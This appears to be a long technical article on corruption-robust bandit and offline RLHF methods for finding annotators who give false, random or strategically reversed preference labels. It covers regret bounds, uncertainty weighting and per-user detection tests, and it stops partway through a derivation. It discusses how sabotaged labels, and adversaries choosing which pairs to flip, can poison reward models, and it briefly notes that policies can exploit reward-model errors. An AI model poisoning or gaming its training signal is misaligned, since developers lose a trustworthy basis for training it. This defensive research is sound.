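# Using corruption-robust bandit methods to find anomalous annotators in AI preference data

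## Why does it matter which person gave a preference label?

Preference data are records of human choices between answers written by an AI system. Annotators, mostly paid contractors, read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the AI system to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

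A preference dataset can contain labels from hundreds of people. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a public dataset, MultiPref, in which 227 annotators labelled 10,461 comparisons. Each comparison has four labels, two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, so each person gave about 184 labels on average. If a few of these annotators clicked without reading or deliberately marked the worse answer, the developer would need to know who they were to throw out their labels, pay someone else to redo the work and stop giving those annotators more. Without that information, the developer would see only that annotators disagreed, and most of those disagreements would probably be honest.

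Bandit theory, the study of algorithms that learn from the reactions of one user after another, has methods that can help. Some keep working when a limited amount of the feedback is false, and one tries to identify the users responsible. Researchers developed these methods with recommender systems in mind, where false feedback comes from sources such as click fraud and fake reviews. Annotators' odd answers have other causes as well.

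Companies still use human labels to build large models. The Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among the training material. The Claude Opus 4.8 card, excerpted by ConductAtlas, mentions workers whom Anthropic engages for "preference selection".

### From labels to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the procedure in three steps. First, labelers write example answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tune a language model on them. Labelers then rank several machine-written answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning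 makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

The last step uses the scores instead of using human labels directly, so the language model can learn to exploit any mistake in the scores. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warns that training can raise the score in this way without producing answers that human judges consider better.

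To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the rule becomes:

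P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, either answer is equally likely to be picked. With a gap of 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. The model therefore allows for disagreement among honest annotators. At a gap of 1, about 27 of every 100 honest labels go to the lower-scoring answer.

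Training chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person picked, so unexpected labels affect the scores more than expected ones. When the two answers' scores differ by 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.73 if the label favors the lower-scoring answer and 0.27 if it favors the higher-scoring one. When the scores differ by 3, the ratio is about twenty to one. A false label therefore has the most influence on pairs that everyone else finds easy.

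### Bandits, ridge regression and regret

A bandit problem involves repeated choices with partial feedback. In the standard example, from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a news website picks a headline for each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. It gets no feedback on the headlines it did not show, so it must sometimes try one that looks second best.

In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also has a description of the situation before it picks. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used features of each visitor and article on Yahoo!'s front page, so one teenager's click on a story about gadgets could inform which article the algorithm picked for the next teenager. Its algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without context on a log of more than 33 million events.

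Their algorithm assumes a linear reward model, in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm has to learn the weights. If "young visitor" has a weight of 0.03 and "gadget story" a weight of 0.02, the model predicts a 5% chance of a click when both apply.

Ridge regression estimates such weights by fitting them to past feedback by least squares, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero when data are scarce. With a single feature that always equals 1 and a penalty of 1, three clicks in four showings give an estimate of 3/(4 + 1) = 0.6, compared with a plain average of 0.75. After 75 clicks in 100 showings, the estimate is 75/101, or about 0.74. If one of the clicks is fake, it raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 in the short record, but by only about 0.01 in the long one.

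Regret measures the algorithm's performance as the total expected reward it lost by not always picking the best option. If 5% of visitors click the best article and 3% click another, showing the second article a hundred times adds two clicks to the algorithm's regret.

An annotator resembles the visitor in a bandit problem, who arrives, sees something and reacts. OpenAI's paper describes its reinforcement-learning stage as a bandit environment, in which the system receives a random prompt, gives one response and collects one reward. But that reward comes from the reward model. The people whose feedback may be false compared answers at an earlier stage, so a method for finding them has to work on those comparisons.

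### Four sources of unusual labels

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model an annotator who does the task properly on any given pair with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. When the two answers' scores differ by 1, an annotator with θ = 0.5 picks the better answer about 62% of the time, close to the 73% expected of an honest annotator. On a pair so easy that honest annotators never err, the same person errs a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues also give a variant in which θ multiplies the score gap, so that low effort makes choices on hard pairs closer to random but barely affects choices on the easiest ones.

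Other annotators give the same answer every time. They might answer "No" to every question in a rating task, or always choose the left-hand answer in a comparison task. Some modern set-ups allow a subtler version of this. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model that handles images and text, the latest reward models propose a ranking before the annotators begin. An annotator who accepts every proposal has also stopped doing the task, but will appear to agree unusually often.

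An annotator who deliberately reverses a label knows which answer is better, or which one the developer wants, and marks the other. The annotator need not be malicious. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that an annotator can have an incentive to misreport a preference because the false report moves the finished model closer to what the annotator wants.

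Other annotators are dissenters, who read both answers, follow the instructions and sincerely prefer the one that most people reject. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the students come from richer families and say no, but the minority who say yes are right about what they need.

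These groups are harder to separate than the list suggests. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research defined "spammer" in conflicting ways, sometimes as a person who answers at random and sometimes as one who repeats a pattern to finish fast. It also reports that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a conscientious person may have no preference between two answers but still has to choose one.

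### Why pooled training treats them alike

Ordinary reward modelling ignores who gave each label. Developers pool all the comparisons, and the reward model receives only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Suppose 100 annotators each label a pair on which every attentive annotator with majority tastes picks A. If 20 of them click at random, about 10 labels go to B. Ten annotators would produce the same count if they always chose the right-hand answer and B was on the right, if they were sabotaging the data, or if they honestly preferred B. In every case the tally is about 90 to 10, and the best-fitting score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is ln 9, or about 2.2.

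Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is absent from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons they win. Each vote counts equally, regardless of the reason for it. In the Pell Grant case, if 80% of the students are well off and everyone votes by income, the reward model scores the answer that omits the grant information ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than the answer that includes it. The gap would be the same even if the other 20% could not afford college without the grant.

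Knowing who gave each label lets a developer compare a person's answers across many pairs. On easy pairs, a random clicker agrees with the majority about half the time, whatever the subject. Someone who always clicks left also agrees about half the time if the developer shuffles the order of the answers, but the developer can see that they chose the left answer every time. A thorough saboteur disagrees with the majority on nearly every pair. A dissenter may agree on arithmetic and cooking but disagree on religion or politics. Real cases will be less clear, especially when a saboteur reverses only a few chosen labels. Liu and colleagues point out that differences in taste already make it hard to tell whether an annotator is making an effort.

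### Two early approaches to filtering

OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to screening annotators in 2022. Their accounts from that year are weak evidence of how either company does so today.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' on the same prompts and answers. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement for both ranking answers and flagging sensitive content, scored the candidates' own writing, and made the final choice by judgement. The labelers who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, slightly less than a separate, unscreened group, at 77.3%. The comparison is loose because the screening measured agreement with the researchers rather than among labelers, but it gives no sign that screening made the group more uniform.

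Anthropic selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing rather than by how often they agreed with its researchers. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge answers well. They spot-checked the writing, mainly that of the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, kept a list of those they liked, and banned a small number whose work was very poor. They hoped that diversity and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would make the dataset as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one. When they later measured agreement on about 320 examples, they and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, apparently because pooling the labels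 averaged out some of the noise.

Neither agreement rate is evidence of bad work. If two honest people share the same scores and every pair has a gap of 1.6, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will agree about 72% of the time. With a gap of 1.1, they will agree about 63% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, attributed much of its noise to difficult and subjective comparisons, and reported that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help. Screening by agreement still became common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists agreement with other annotators and with experts as the two standard criteria.

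In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) traces the split to different ideas of what annotators are for. OpenAI's team wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences, with the labelers as an extension of the researchers. On that view, a labeler who keeps disagreeing with the researchers is doing the job badly. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as treating their judgements as independent evidence. Agreement can still be a fair check if that evidence concerns a fact. But if the annotators are there to show what a population wants, Coyne argues, agreement is the wrong test, because a divided population should produce conflicting labels.

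The bandit methods make narrower assumptions. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the method for naming users, assumes that a small fraction of users are corrupt, that they behave normally most of the time and falsify their feedback occasionally, and that the total falsification stays below a fixed limit, called the corruption budget. Its test flags a user when the preferences inferred from their feedback are too far from those of similar users. Run on preference labels, the test would give the developer a list of names, but whether those people deserve to lose their work depends on why they stood out. Which of the four sources fits a theory built for a small amount of adversarial corruption?

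## What does a corruption budget assume, and what does it guarantee?

A corruption budget, written C, is an upper limit on the total amount of false feedback that a learning algorithm receives. It doesn't restrict who supplies the false feedback or why. The theory covers both saboteurs and people who click at random, as long as their combined false feedback stays small. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the idea with examples of both deliberate and unintentional corruption. In one, bots repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, so that it looks unpopular. In another, building work next door makes a restaurant worse for a while.

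By assuming a corruption budget C, theorists can prove an upper bound on regret that rises with C. The bound concerns the quality of the algorithm's choices, so an algorithm can meet it without identifying any false reports.

### Magnitude and count

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1. An adversary can change the rewards before the learner receives one. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the corruption budget C limits the sum of these changes over all rounds.

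Other researchers count the corrupted rounds, as *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) does. The two measures can differ greatly. If an adversary raises 1,000 ratings by 0.01 each, the total magnitude is 10 but the count is 1,000.

For preference labels, the magnitude and count of corruption are the same, as Di, He and Gu (2024) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. A label is 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses, so each flip changes it by 1 and C is the number of flips.

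However, nobody can determine that number from a dataset. A flip is a label that differs from the one the preference model would have produced, and the model's label is partly random. An honest label may therefore favor the worse answer, and flipping it would produce a label for the better one.

### Before or after the learner's choice

In each round of Lykouris and colleagues' model, the learner sets a probability for each arm, the environment draws the rewards, the adversary changes them, and then the learner draws an arm. The adversary knows the probabilities and everything that happened earlier, but not which arm will be drawn. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same order for problems with features.

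This order lets the learner protect itself by choosing at random. If it picks an arm 10% of the time, an attack on that arm alone reaches the learner only one time in ten, but every attempt counts against the budget.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) assumes an adversary with more information. This adversary acts after seeing the learner's choice and its true reward, and the budget counts only the change to that one reward. The adversary uses no budget on options the learner didn't choose, so choosing at random no longer helps the learner. Researchers call this a strong adversary, and they call one that must act before the choice a weak adversary.

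An annotator reads both answers before labelling them, so a dishonest annotator is a strong adversary. Di and colleagues assume an adversary of this kind, who sees the pair and the true preference and decides only whether to flip the label. They argue that earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in which the adversary had to act before the learner picked a pair, matches real attacks poorly.

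### From a multiplied cost to an added one

Ordinary bandit algorithms can fail after very little corruption. Active arm elimination, a standard method, tries the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward is clearly below another's. An adversary who corrupts the early rounds can get the best arm dropped, and the algorithm never recovers. The number of rounds the adversary must corrupt grows only with the logarithm of T, the total number of rounds.

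Lykouris and colleagues ran several copies of the method at different speeds. Each slow copy handles a small random share of the rounds, so it receives a small share of the corruption. When a slow copy rejects an arm, the faster copies drop it too. The algorithm does not need C as an input, but its regret bound grows in proportion to C. When the arms are hard to tell apart, the bound is of order K^1.5 × C × √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

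*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the multiplicative dependence on corruption with an additive one, giving a regret bound of order √(KT) + KC. Its algorithm, BARBAR, works in increasingly long periods and bases its estimates on the previous period alone. It tries arms that look worse less often but never drops them, so a burst of false rewards can mislead it only for a while.

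With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, √(KT) is 1,000. A corruption budget of 10 raises the newer bound from 1,000 to 1,100, and a budget of 100 raises it to 2,000. The older bound already allows a regret of 100,000 at a budget of 10, as much as a learner would lose by missing the maximum reward in every round.

Contextual problems are harder because the options change each round, so the algorithm cannot simply return to the same arm. It must pool what it learns through d features. Earlier algorithms for this setting again had regret of order dC√T. CW-OFUL, by He and colleagues, has regret of order d√T + dC. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes additive bounds as the standard benchmark and CW-OFUL's bound as optimal.

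### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Di and colleagues give a short proof for preference labels, adapted from earlier work on ordinary bandits. Suppose there are d possible answers, where one is better than the rest by a fixed amount and the rest are equally good. The adversary knows which answer is better, and replaces the label with a coin flip the first C times the learner compares that answer with another. Labels for comparisons between two of the other answers are coin flips anyway.

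Every label is therefore random until the learner has tested the best answer C times. Each round tests two answers, so after dC/4 rounds at most half of the d answers can have been tested C times. If the best answer is not one of them, the learner still has no information about it and has lost a fixed amount in almost every round, for a total loss of order dC. With 50 answers and a budget of 1,000, this phase lasts at least 12,500 rounds.

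A better algorithm would not help, because the labels contain nothing to learn from. The adversary only needed to give random labels, not consistently false ones, on the comparisons that mattered.

A separate proof shows that regret of order d√T is unavoidable even with honest labels. The two proofs use different hard problems, so no single problem has to cause both losses. The sum of the two losses is still the right order, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) uses similar reasoning to add a third term for labels that arrive late.

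### How the weights limit the damage

CW-OFUL is a form of ridge regression in which some observations count for less. Let x be the feature vector of the chosen option. The algorithm keeps a data matrix M, which starts as the ridge penalty λ times the identity matrix and grows by w x xᵀ after each observation with weight w. The matrix records how much evidence the algorithm has in each direction of the feature space. The quantity

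‖x‖ = √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

is then large when x points in a direction with little data and small when the algorithm has seen many similar cases. The weight is

w = min(1, α/‖x‖)

where α is a threshold that the designer sets. Familiar cases count in full, and unfamiliar ones count for less.

Consider­ing a single feature that always equals 1, with a penalty of 1, M starts at 1, so ‖x‖ is also 1, and with α = 0.1 the first observation gets a weight of 0.1. The weights rise as data accumulate and reach 1 after about 180 observations. If the true reward is always 0 but the first ten rewards are false and equal 1, ordinary ridge regression estimates 10/11, or 0.91, after those ten observations, while the weighted version estimates 0.55.

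To see why this works in general, write each observed reward as the true expected reward plus noise plus a corruption c. The weighted estimate is M⁻¹ times the sum of w x times the observed reward. Corruption therefore shifts the estimate by

M⁻¹ (w₁c₁x₁ + w₂c₂x₂ + …)

He et al. measure the size of a shift v as √(vᵀMv), which counts directions with more data more heavily. The total shift's size is at most the sum of its parts' sizes, and each part's size is at most |c| × w × ‖x‖. New data can never increase ‖x‖, so it never exceeds its value when the algorithm set the weight. By the definition of the weight, w × ‖x‖ is therefore at most α. Each corruption contributes at most α|c|, and all of them together at most αC.

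In the example, the bound αC is 0.1 × 10 = 1. With one feature, the size of a shift is √M times the change in the estimate, and √M is about 1.5 after ten observations. The estimate can therefore move by at most 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, and it moved by 0.55.

Without the weights, ‖x‖ is in general bounded only by a constant, so the shift can be of order C. The algorithm would have to allow for an error that large in every later round, which produces the older regret term of dC√T. With the weights and α of order √d/C, the shift is of order √d, no larger than the error from ordinary noise.

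This protection adds to the regret bound because the algorithm learns less from observations it has partly discounted. In He and colleagues' proof, rounds with full weight contribute regret of order d√T, and rounds with reduced weight contribute d^1.5/α, which equals dC for this choice of α. The second amount depends on the budget the designer allowed for, and it stays in the bound even if all the feedback is uncorrupted.

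The weight depends on the features of the chosen option and of past options, but not on the label or who gave it. An honest annotator and a saboteur who label the same pair at the same moment therefore get the same weight. Di and colleagues describe their similar weights as inducing skepticism towards potentially "untrustworthy" feedback, but these weights discount unfamiliar comparisons regardless of who labels them. The weights limit the damage from corruption, but identifying corrupted users requires a separate test.

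### RCDB, the version for preference labels

Di and colleagues adapted the method to contextual dueling bandits. Their algorithm, RCDB, shows two answers in each round and receives one label. Its regret measures how far both answers fall short of the best available one.

RCDB assumes that scores follow the linear reward model, with d known features and unknown weights θ. For each past comparison, let x be the difference between the two answers' features, o the label received and P the probability that the current model gives to the first answer. RCDB solves

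λθ + sum of w (P − o) x = 0

When every weight w is 1, this is ordinary penalized maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model. RCDB uses the same kind of weight as CW-OFUL, but computes it from the difference between two options' features instead of one option's features. It then picks the pair that maximizes the options' combined score plus a bonus for pairs whose difference is still uncertain.

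The argument for αC carries over almost unchanged. A flip changes o by exactly 1, so it contributes at most w × ‖x‖, which is at most α. The resulting regret is of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ

The new constant, κ, is the smallest possible slope of the curve linking score gaps to choice probabilities. It measures how informative the least informative comparison is. When two answers have equal scores, the Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of 0.25, so raising one score by 0.1 changes the choice probability by about 2.5 percentage points. At a gap of 4, the slope is about 0.018, and the same change in score changes the probability by less than 0.2 points. Nearly everyone already picks the better answer at that gap, so the labels provide little information about how much better it is.

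This constant can dominate the bound. The value of 1/κ is about 9.5 when the largest possible gap is 2, about 57 when it is 4, and about 405 when it is 6.

Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, (d√T + dC)/κ, so the result is optimal for link functions in general. However, their proof uses a curve with the same low slope in the middle, whereas the Bradley–Terry curve is steep there. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, uses this steepness to remove κ from the main term in T. The corruption term still depends on κ, because a strong adversary can wait for pairs where the slope is low and flip those labels. RCDB-S also adds a start-up term that grows with d²/κ². With 50 features and a largest gap of 2, that term is about 250,000 before constants, so the improvement matters only in very long runs.

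RCDB did better than existing dueling-bandit algorithms under several types of attack in the paper's experiments, but these used synthetic data and involved no human annotators.

### When C is unknown

Setting α requires knowing C, the number of false labels, which no developer knows. Di and colleagues follow He and colleagues in replacing C with a tolerance threshold, C̄. If at most C̄ labels are false, regret is of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If more are false, the only remaining bound is of order T, which any algorithm meets.

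Setting C̄ to √T doesn't change the order of the regret bound, because dC̄ then equals d√T. A higher C̄ lets the algorithm tolerate more corruption but weakens the guarantee for clean data.

He et al. prove that this trade-off is unavoidable against a strong adversary. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R, corruption of order R/d is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T. An algorithm that does well on clean data must soon stop testing options that look inferior, so an adversary who can see its choices can hide a good option by corrupting only those few tests. For the best possible clean regret, d√T, corruption of order √T is enough.

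A weak adversary must choose its corruption before seeing the learner's action, so it cannot target actions as precisely as a strong one. Against a weak adversary, the algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues need no estimate of C. For contextual problems with a weak adversary and independently drawn contexts, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* cites a regret bound of order d√T + d^1.5 C that also holds when C is unknown. These results do not cover annotators who read the pair before labeling it.

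### How much corruption the bound allows

Suppose there are 100,000 rounds and 50 features, and regret is at most 1 per round, so total regret cannot exceed 100,000. The following figures leave out constants, logarithms and κ, and assume the developer knows C.

| Flipped labels (C) | Share of labels | Cost of corruption (dC) | Whole bound (d√T + dC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 15,800 |
| 316 | 0.3% | 15,800 | 31,600 |
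| 1,000 | 1% | 50,000 | 65,800 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 100,000 | 115,800 |

At 316 flips (√T), corruption adds as much to the bound as ordinary learning does. At 2,000 flips, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

More data would not solve this problem if a fixed share s of the labels is false. The corruption budget C then equals sT, and corruption adds dsT to the bound on total loss, or ds per round for any T. With 50 features and 1% false labels, the bound on the average loss never falls below 0.5, half of the maximum. With 2% false labels, it never falls below the maximum, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is strong only when false labels become rarer as the dataset grows, and a developer should not expect that after hiring more people from the same pool.

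The MultiPref dataset has roughly 42,000 labels, and the square root of that is about 205. The average annotator gave 184 labels, so one such person who reversed all of theirs would use up nearly the whole tolerance.

These figures show how the bound scales and are not forecasts. With a largest gap of 2, including κ raises the bound for clean data alone from 15,800 to about 150,000, which is already too large to guarantee anything. Adding features also raises the bound, and with 1,000 of them d√T is 316,000. An algorithm may do much better in practice than its worst-case bound, but then the evidence for its robustness has to come from experiments.

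### Errors that fade over time

A budget that allows arbitrary attacks may be too pessimistic for ordinary people, who tend to make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. In its model, the error distorts the person's sense of how much better one option is, rather than flipping the label directly. If two options are equally good and the error adds 0.1 to the first option's perceived advantage, a person following the Bradley–Terry model picks the first option 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.

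The error in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller ρ is, the faster this bound shrinks. With ρ = 0.5 and a constant of 1, the largest possible error is 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000. The total error over T rounds is of order T^ρ, which replaces C.

Cheng and colleagues prove that regret is at least of order d × max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ, and they give an algorithm that matches this rate when ρ is known. They had expected that milder errors might make learning easier, but the lower bound has the same form as for arbitrary corruption with the same total. They say only that this "hints" at equal difficulty, because their options have curved utilities and the results they compare against assume linear scores.

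Errors with ρ up to 0.5 therefore do not change the order of the regret. With ρ = 0.75 and 100,000 rounds, T^ρ is about 5,600, while √T is about 316.

The model is hard to apply to annotation because it assumes that errors fade with the total number of labels, not with each annotator's experience. Every new annotator starts inexperienced, so staff turnover brings the early errors back. If each of MultiPref's 227 annotators improved at ρ = 0.5 over 184 labels, the total error would be of order 227 × √184, or about 3,100. If one person improved at that rate over all the labels, it would be of order 205. The fading-error result therefore fits a single long-term user of a personalized system better than a large workforce.

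### A fixed dataset with a contaminated share

Bandit algorithms choose which pairs to show, but a developer with a finished preference dataset cannot, and usually thinks of bad labels as a percentage. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and changes up to a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way, including the labels and the recorded features of the answers.

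Their method begins with trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for the reward model and the subset of comparisons, a fraction 1 − ε of the total, that together give the highest likelihood. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between fitting a model and keeping the comparisons that the model explains best, until the gain becomes small. The method then chooses a policy, a rule for picking actions, that performs well under the least favorable reward model still compatible with the data.

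How well this works depends on coverage, meaning which differences between options the comparisons include. If long answers in a dataset are always polite and short ones always rude, no estimator can separate the value of length from the value of politeness. Mandal and colleagues prove three results about the gap between the chosen policy and the best one. The last column leaves out all other factors, including the number of features.

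| Coverage condition | What the data must contain | Rate | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Enough variation in every feature direction | about ε | 0.01 |
| Low relative condition number | Enough variation in the directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio, in addition to a relative condition on the comparisons | Good coverage of the target policy's average features | √ε | 0.10 |

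The "about" in the first row omits a factor of e^√(log(1/ε)), which multiplies ε in the exact rate. At ε = 1% that factor is about 8.5, so uniform coverage gives about 0.09, hardly better than the 0.1 given by √ε. The advantage of uniform coverage grows only as ε falls. The proof also requires on the order of d/ε² comparisons, or 500,000 for 50 features and 1% contamination.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, find a similar pattern for systems with several interacting agents. They assume that less than half of the data is corrupt. The error is roughly proportional to ε only with uniform coverage, and scales as √ε under a weaker condition.

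These results assume that a fixed share of labels is bad. Their guarantees still hold in that case, but with an error that more data cannot remove. The results also assume that rewards are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues tested their method in simulations of a large grid world and left fine-tuning language models to future work.

Unlike the uncertainty weights, trimming uses the labels, which matters for finding bad annotators. It discards the comparisons whose recorded choices are least likely under the fitted model. Many of these choices may be honest, and the method discards the same share of comparisons whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. A developer could count how many discarded labels came from each annotator, but the theorems give no threshold for this count because their model of the data does not include annotators.

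## How does the bandit test for corrupted users work?

Wang and colleagues keep a separate record for each user to find out who falsified feedback. Their RCLUB-WCU algorithm groups users with the same tastes and recommends items to them. Their OCCUD algorithm then applies a residual test to each user and flags those who differ too much from their group. Wang (2025) reprints the work in a doctoral thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, and traces the problem to bot detection, an application that collaborators at Adobe Research had proposed.

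### Many users, few tastes, occasional falsehoods

Wang and colleagues call their problem LOCUD, short for "Learning and Online Corrupted Users Detection from bandit feedback". In each round, one of u users arrives, the system recommends one item from a list, and the user returns a numerical reward. User i has an unknown preference vector θᵢ and each item has a known feature vector x, both of length at most 1. The reward is

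r = xᵀθᵢ + noise + c

where c is the corruption. For a normal user c is always 0. A corrupted user can choose it freely in any round, within a corruption budget C that covers all users together.

Corrupted users also have preference vectors, which may be copied from normal users, so in this model a user is corrupted when they depart from their own usual behavior. A user with stable but unusual tastes counts as normal.

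The theory rests on several further assumptions:

- The users fall into m groups, where m is much smaller than u. Everyone in a group has exactly the same preference vector, but the system knows neither the groups nor their number.
- The vectors of any two groups lie at least a distance γ apart. The value of γ is unknown but greater than 0.
- Each round's user is a uniformly random draw from all the users.
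- The items on offer are independent draws from a fixed distribution that varies in every direction of the feature space. This resembles the uniform-coverage condition for fixed datasets.

In another chapter of the thesis, Wang calls the assumption of identical tastes strong, because similar people may still differ. Wang develops grouping algorithms there that tolerate small differences in taste, but they do not test for corrupted users.

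### How RCLUB-WCU forms groups

RCLUB-WCU starts with a complete graph, in which every user has a link to every other user. The algorithm puts two users in the same group if a chain of links connects them, so at first everyone is in one group.

When a user arrives, the algorithm adds up the records of everyone in that user's current group and fits a single preference vector to them by weighted ridge regression. It then recommends the item with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty bonus.

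After receiving the reward, the algorithm updates the user's own record. It gives the new observation an uncertainty weight with a threshold α, as in CW-OFUL, but the weight depends only on that user's past data. A new user's first observations therefore get low weights, even if the system already has a lot of data on the group.

The algorithm next refits the user's own weighted estimate and compares it with the estimate of every user still linked to them. If two estimates are too far apart, the algorithm deletes the link between those users.

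The algorithm never restores a deleted link. One wrong deletion usually does no harm, because the two users remain connected through other members of their group. Failing to delete a link between two different groups is more serious, because a single remaining link merges them. To separate two groups of 100 users, the algorithm has to delete all 10,000 links between them.

Grouping reduces regret because the bandit pools feedback from users in the same group. Ignoring logarithms, the main term in the regret bound is d√(mT) for m groups, compared with d√(uT) for u users with a separate learner each. With 1,000 users in 10 groups, the main term is ten times smaller. The bound also has a corruption term of order mdC and a term for the early rounds, when the groups are still unclear. If C is unknown, Wang and colleagues replace it with √T, as He and colleagues did for a single user.

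*Online Influence Maximization with Semi-Bandit Feedback under Corruptions* (2024) describes this work as extending He and colleagues' method to clustered users and adding a detector. The 2024 paper uses the weighted regression for its own problem but does not use the detector.

### A deletion rule that barely tightens

As printed, the algorithm deletes the link between users i and j if

‖θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ‖ ≥ α₁ (f(nᵢ) + f(nⱼ) + αC)

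Here θ̂ᵢ is user i's weighted estimate, nᵢ is the number of observations from that user, and α₁ is a constant that the designer chooses. The function f(n) = √((1 + ln(1 + n))/(1 + n)) falls from 1 with no data to about 0.09 after 1,000 observations.

The αC term doesn't fall as users give more data. The regret theorem sets α to (√d + √λ)/C, so αC equals √d + √λ whatever the corruption budget C is. With 50 features and a ridge penalty λ of 1, that is about 8.07. The bracket is then 10.07 when the system has no data and 8.25 when both users have given 1,000 observations.

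Preference vectors have length at most 1, so any two are at most 2 apart. If α₁ is 0.25 or more, the cutoff stays above 2, so the rule can't separate two groups once the estimates are accurate. A smaller α₁ works only if it is below about γ/8.07, and the designer doesn't know γ.

The appendix supports a different rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, it bounds the error of every user's weighted estimate by

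(√(2 ln(u/δ) + d ln(1 + nᵢ/(λd))) + √λ + αC) / √(λ + λmin(Mᵢ))

where Mᵢ is the user's weighted data matrix without the ridge penalty and λmin is its smallest eigenvalue, a measure of the evidence in the least explored direction. In this formula αC sits above a denominator that grows with the data, so its effect shrinks.

Suppose the cutoff is the sum of the two users' error bounds. Two users from the same group have the same true vector, so their estimates can't be further apart than that sum, and the algorithm keeps their link. For two users from different groups, each error bound eventually drops below γ/4. The cutoff is then below γ/2 and their estimates are more than γ/2 apart, so the algorithm deletes the link.

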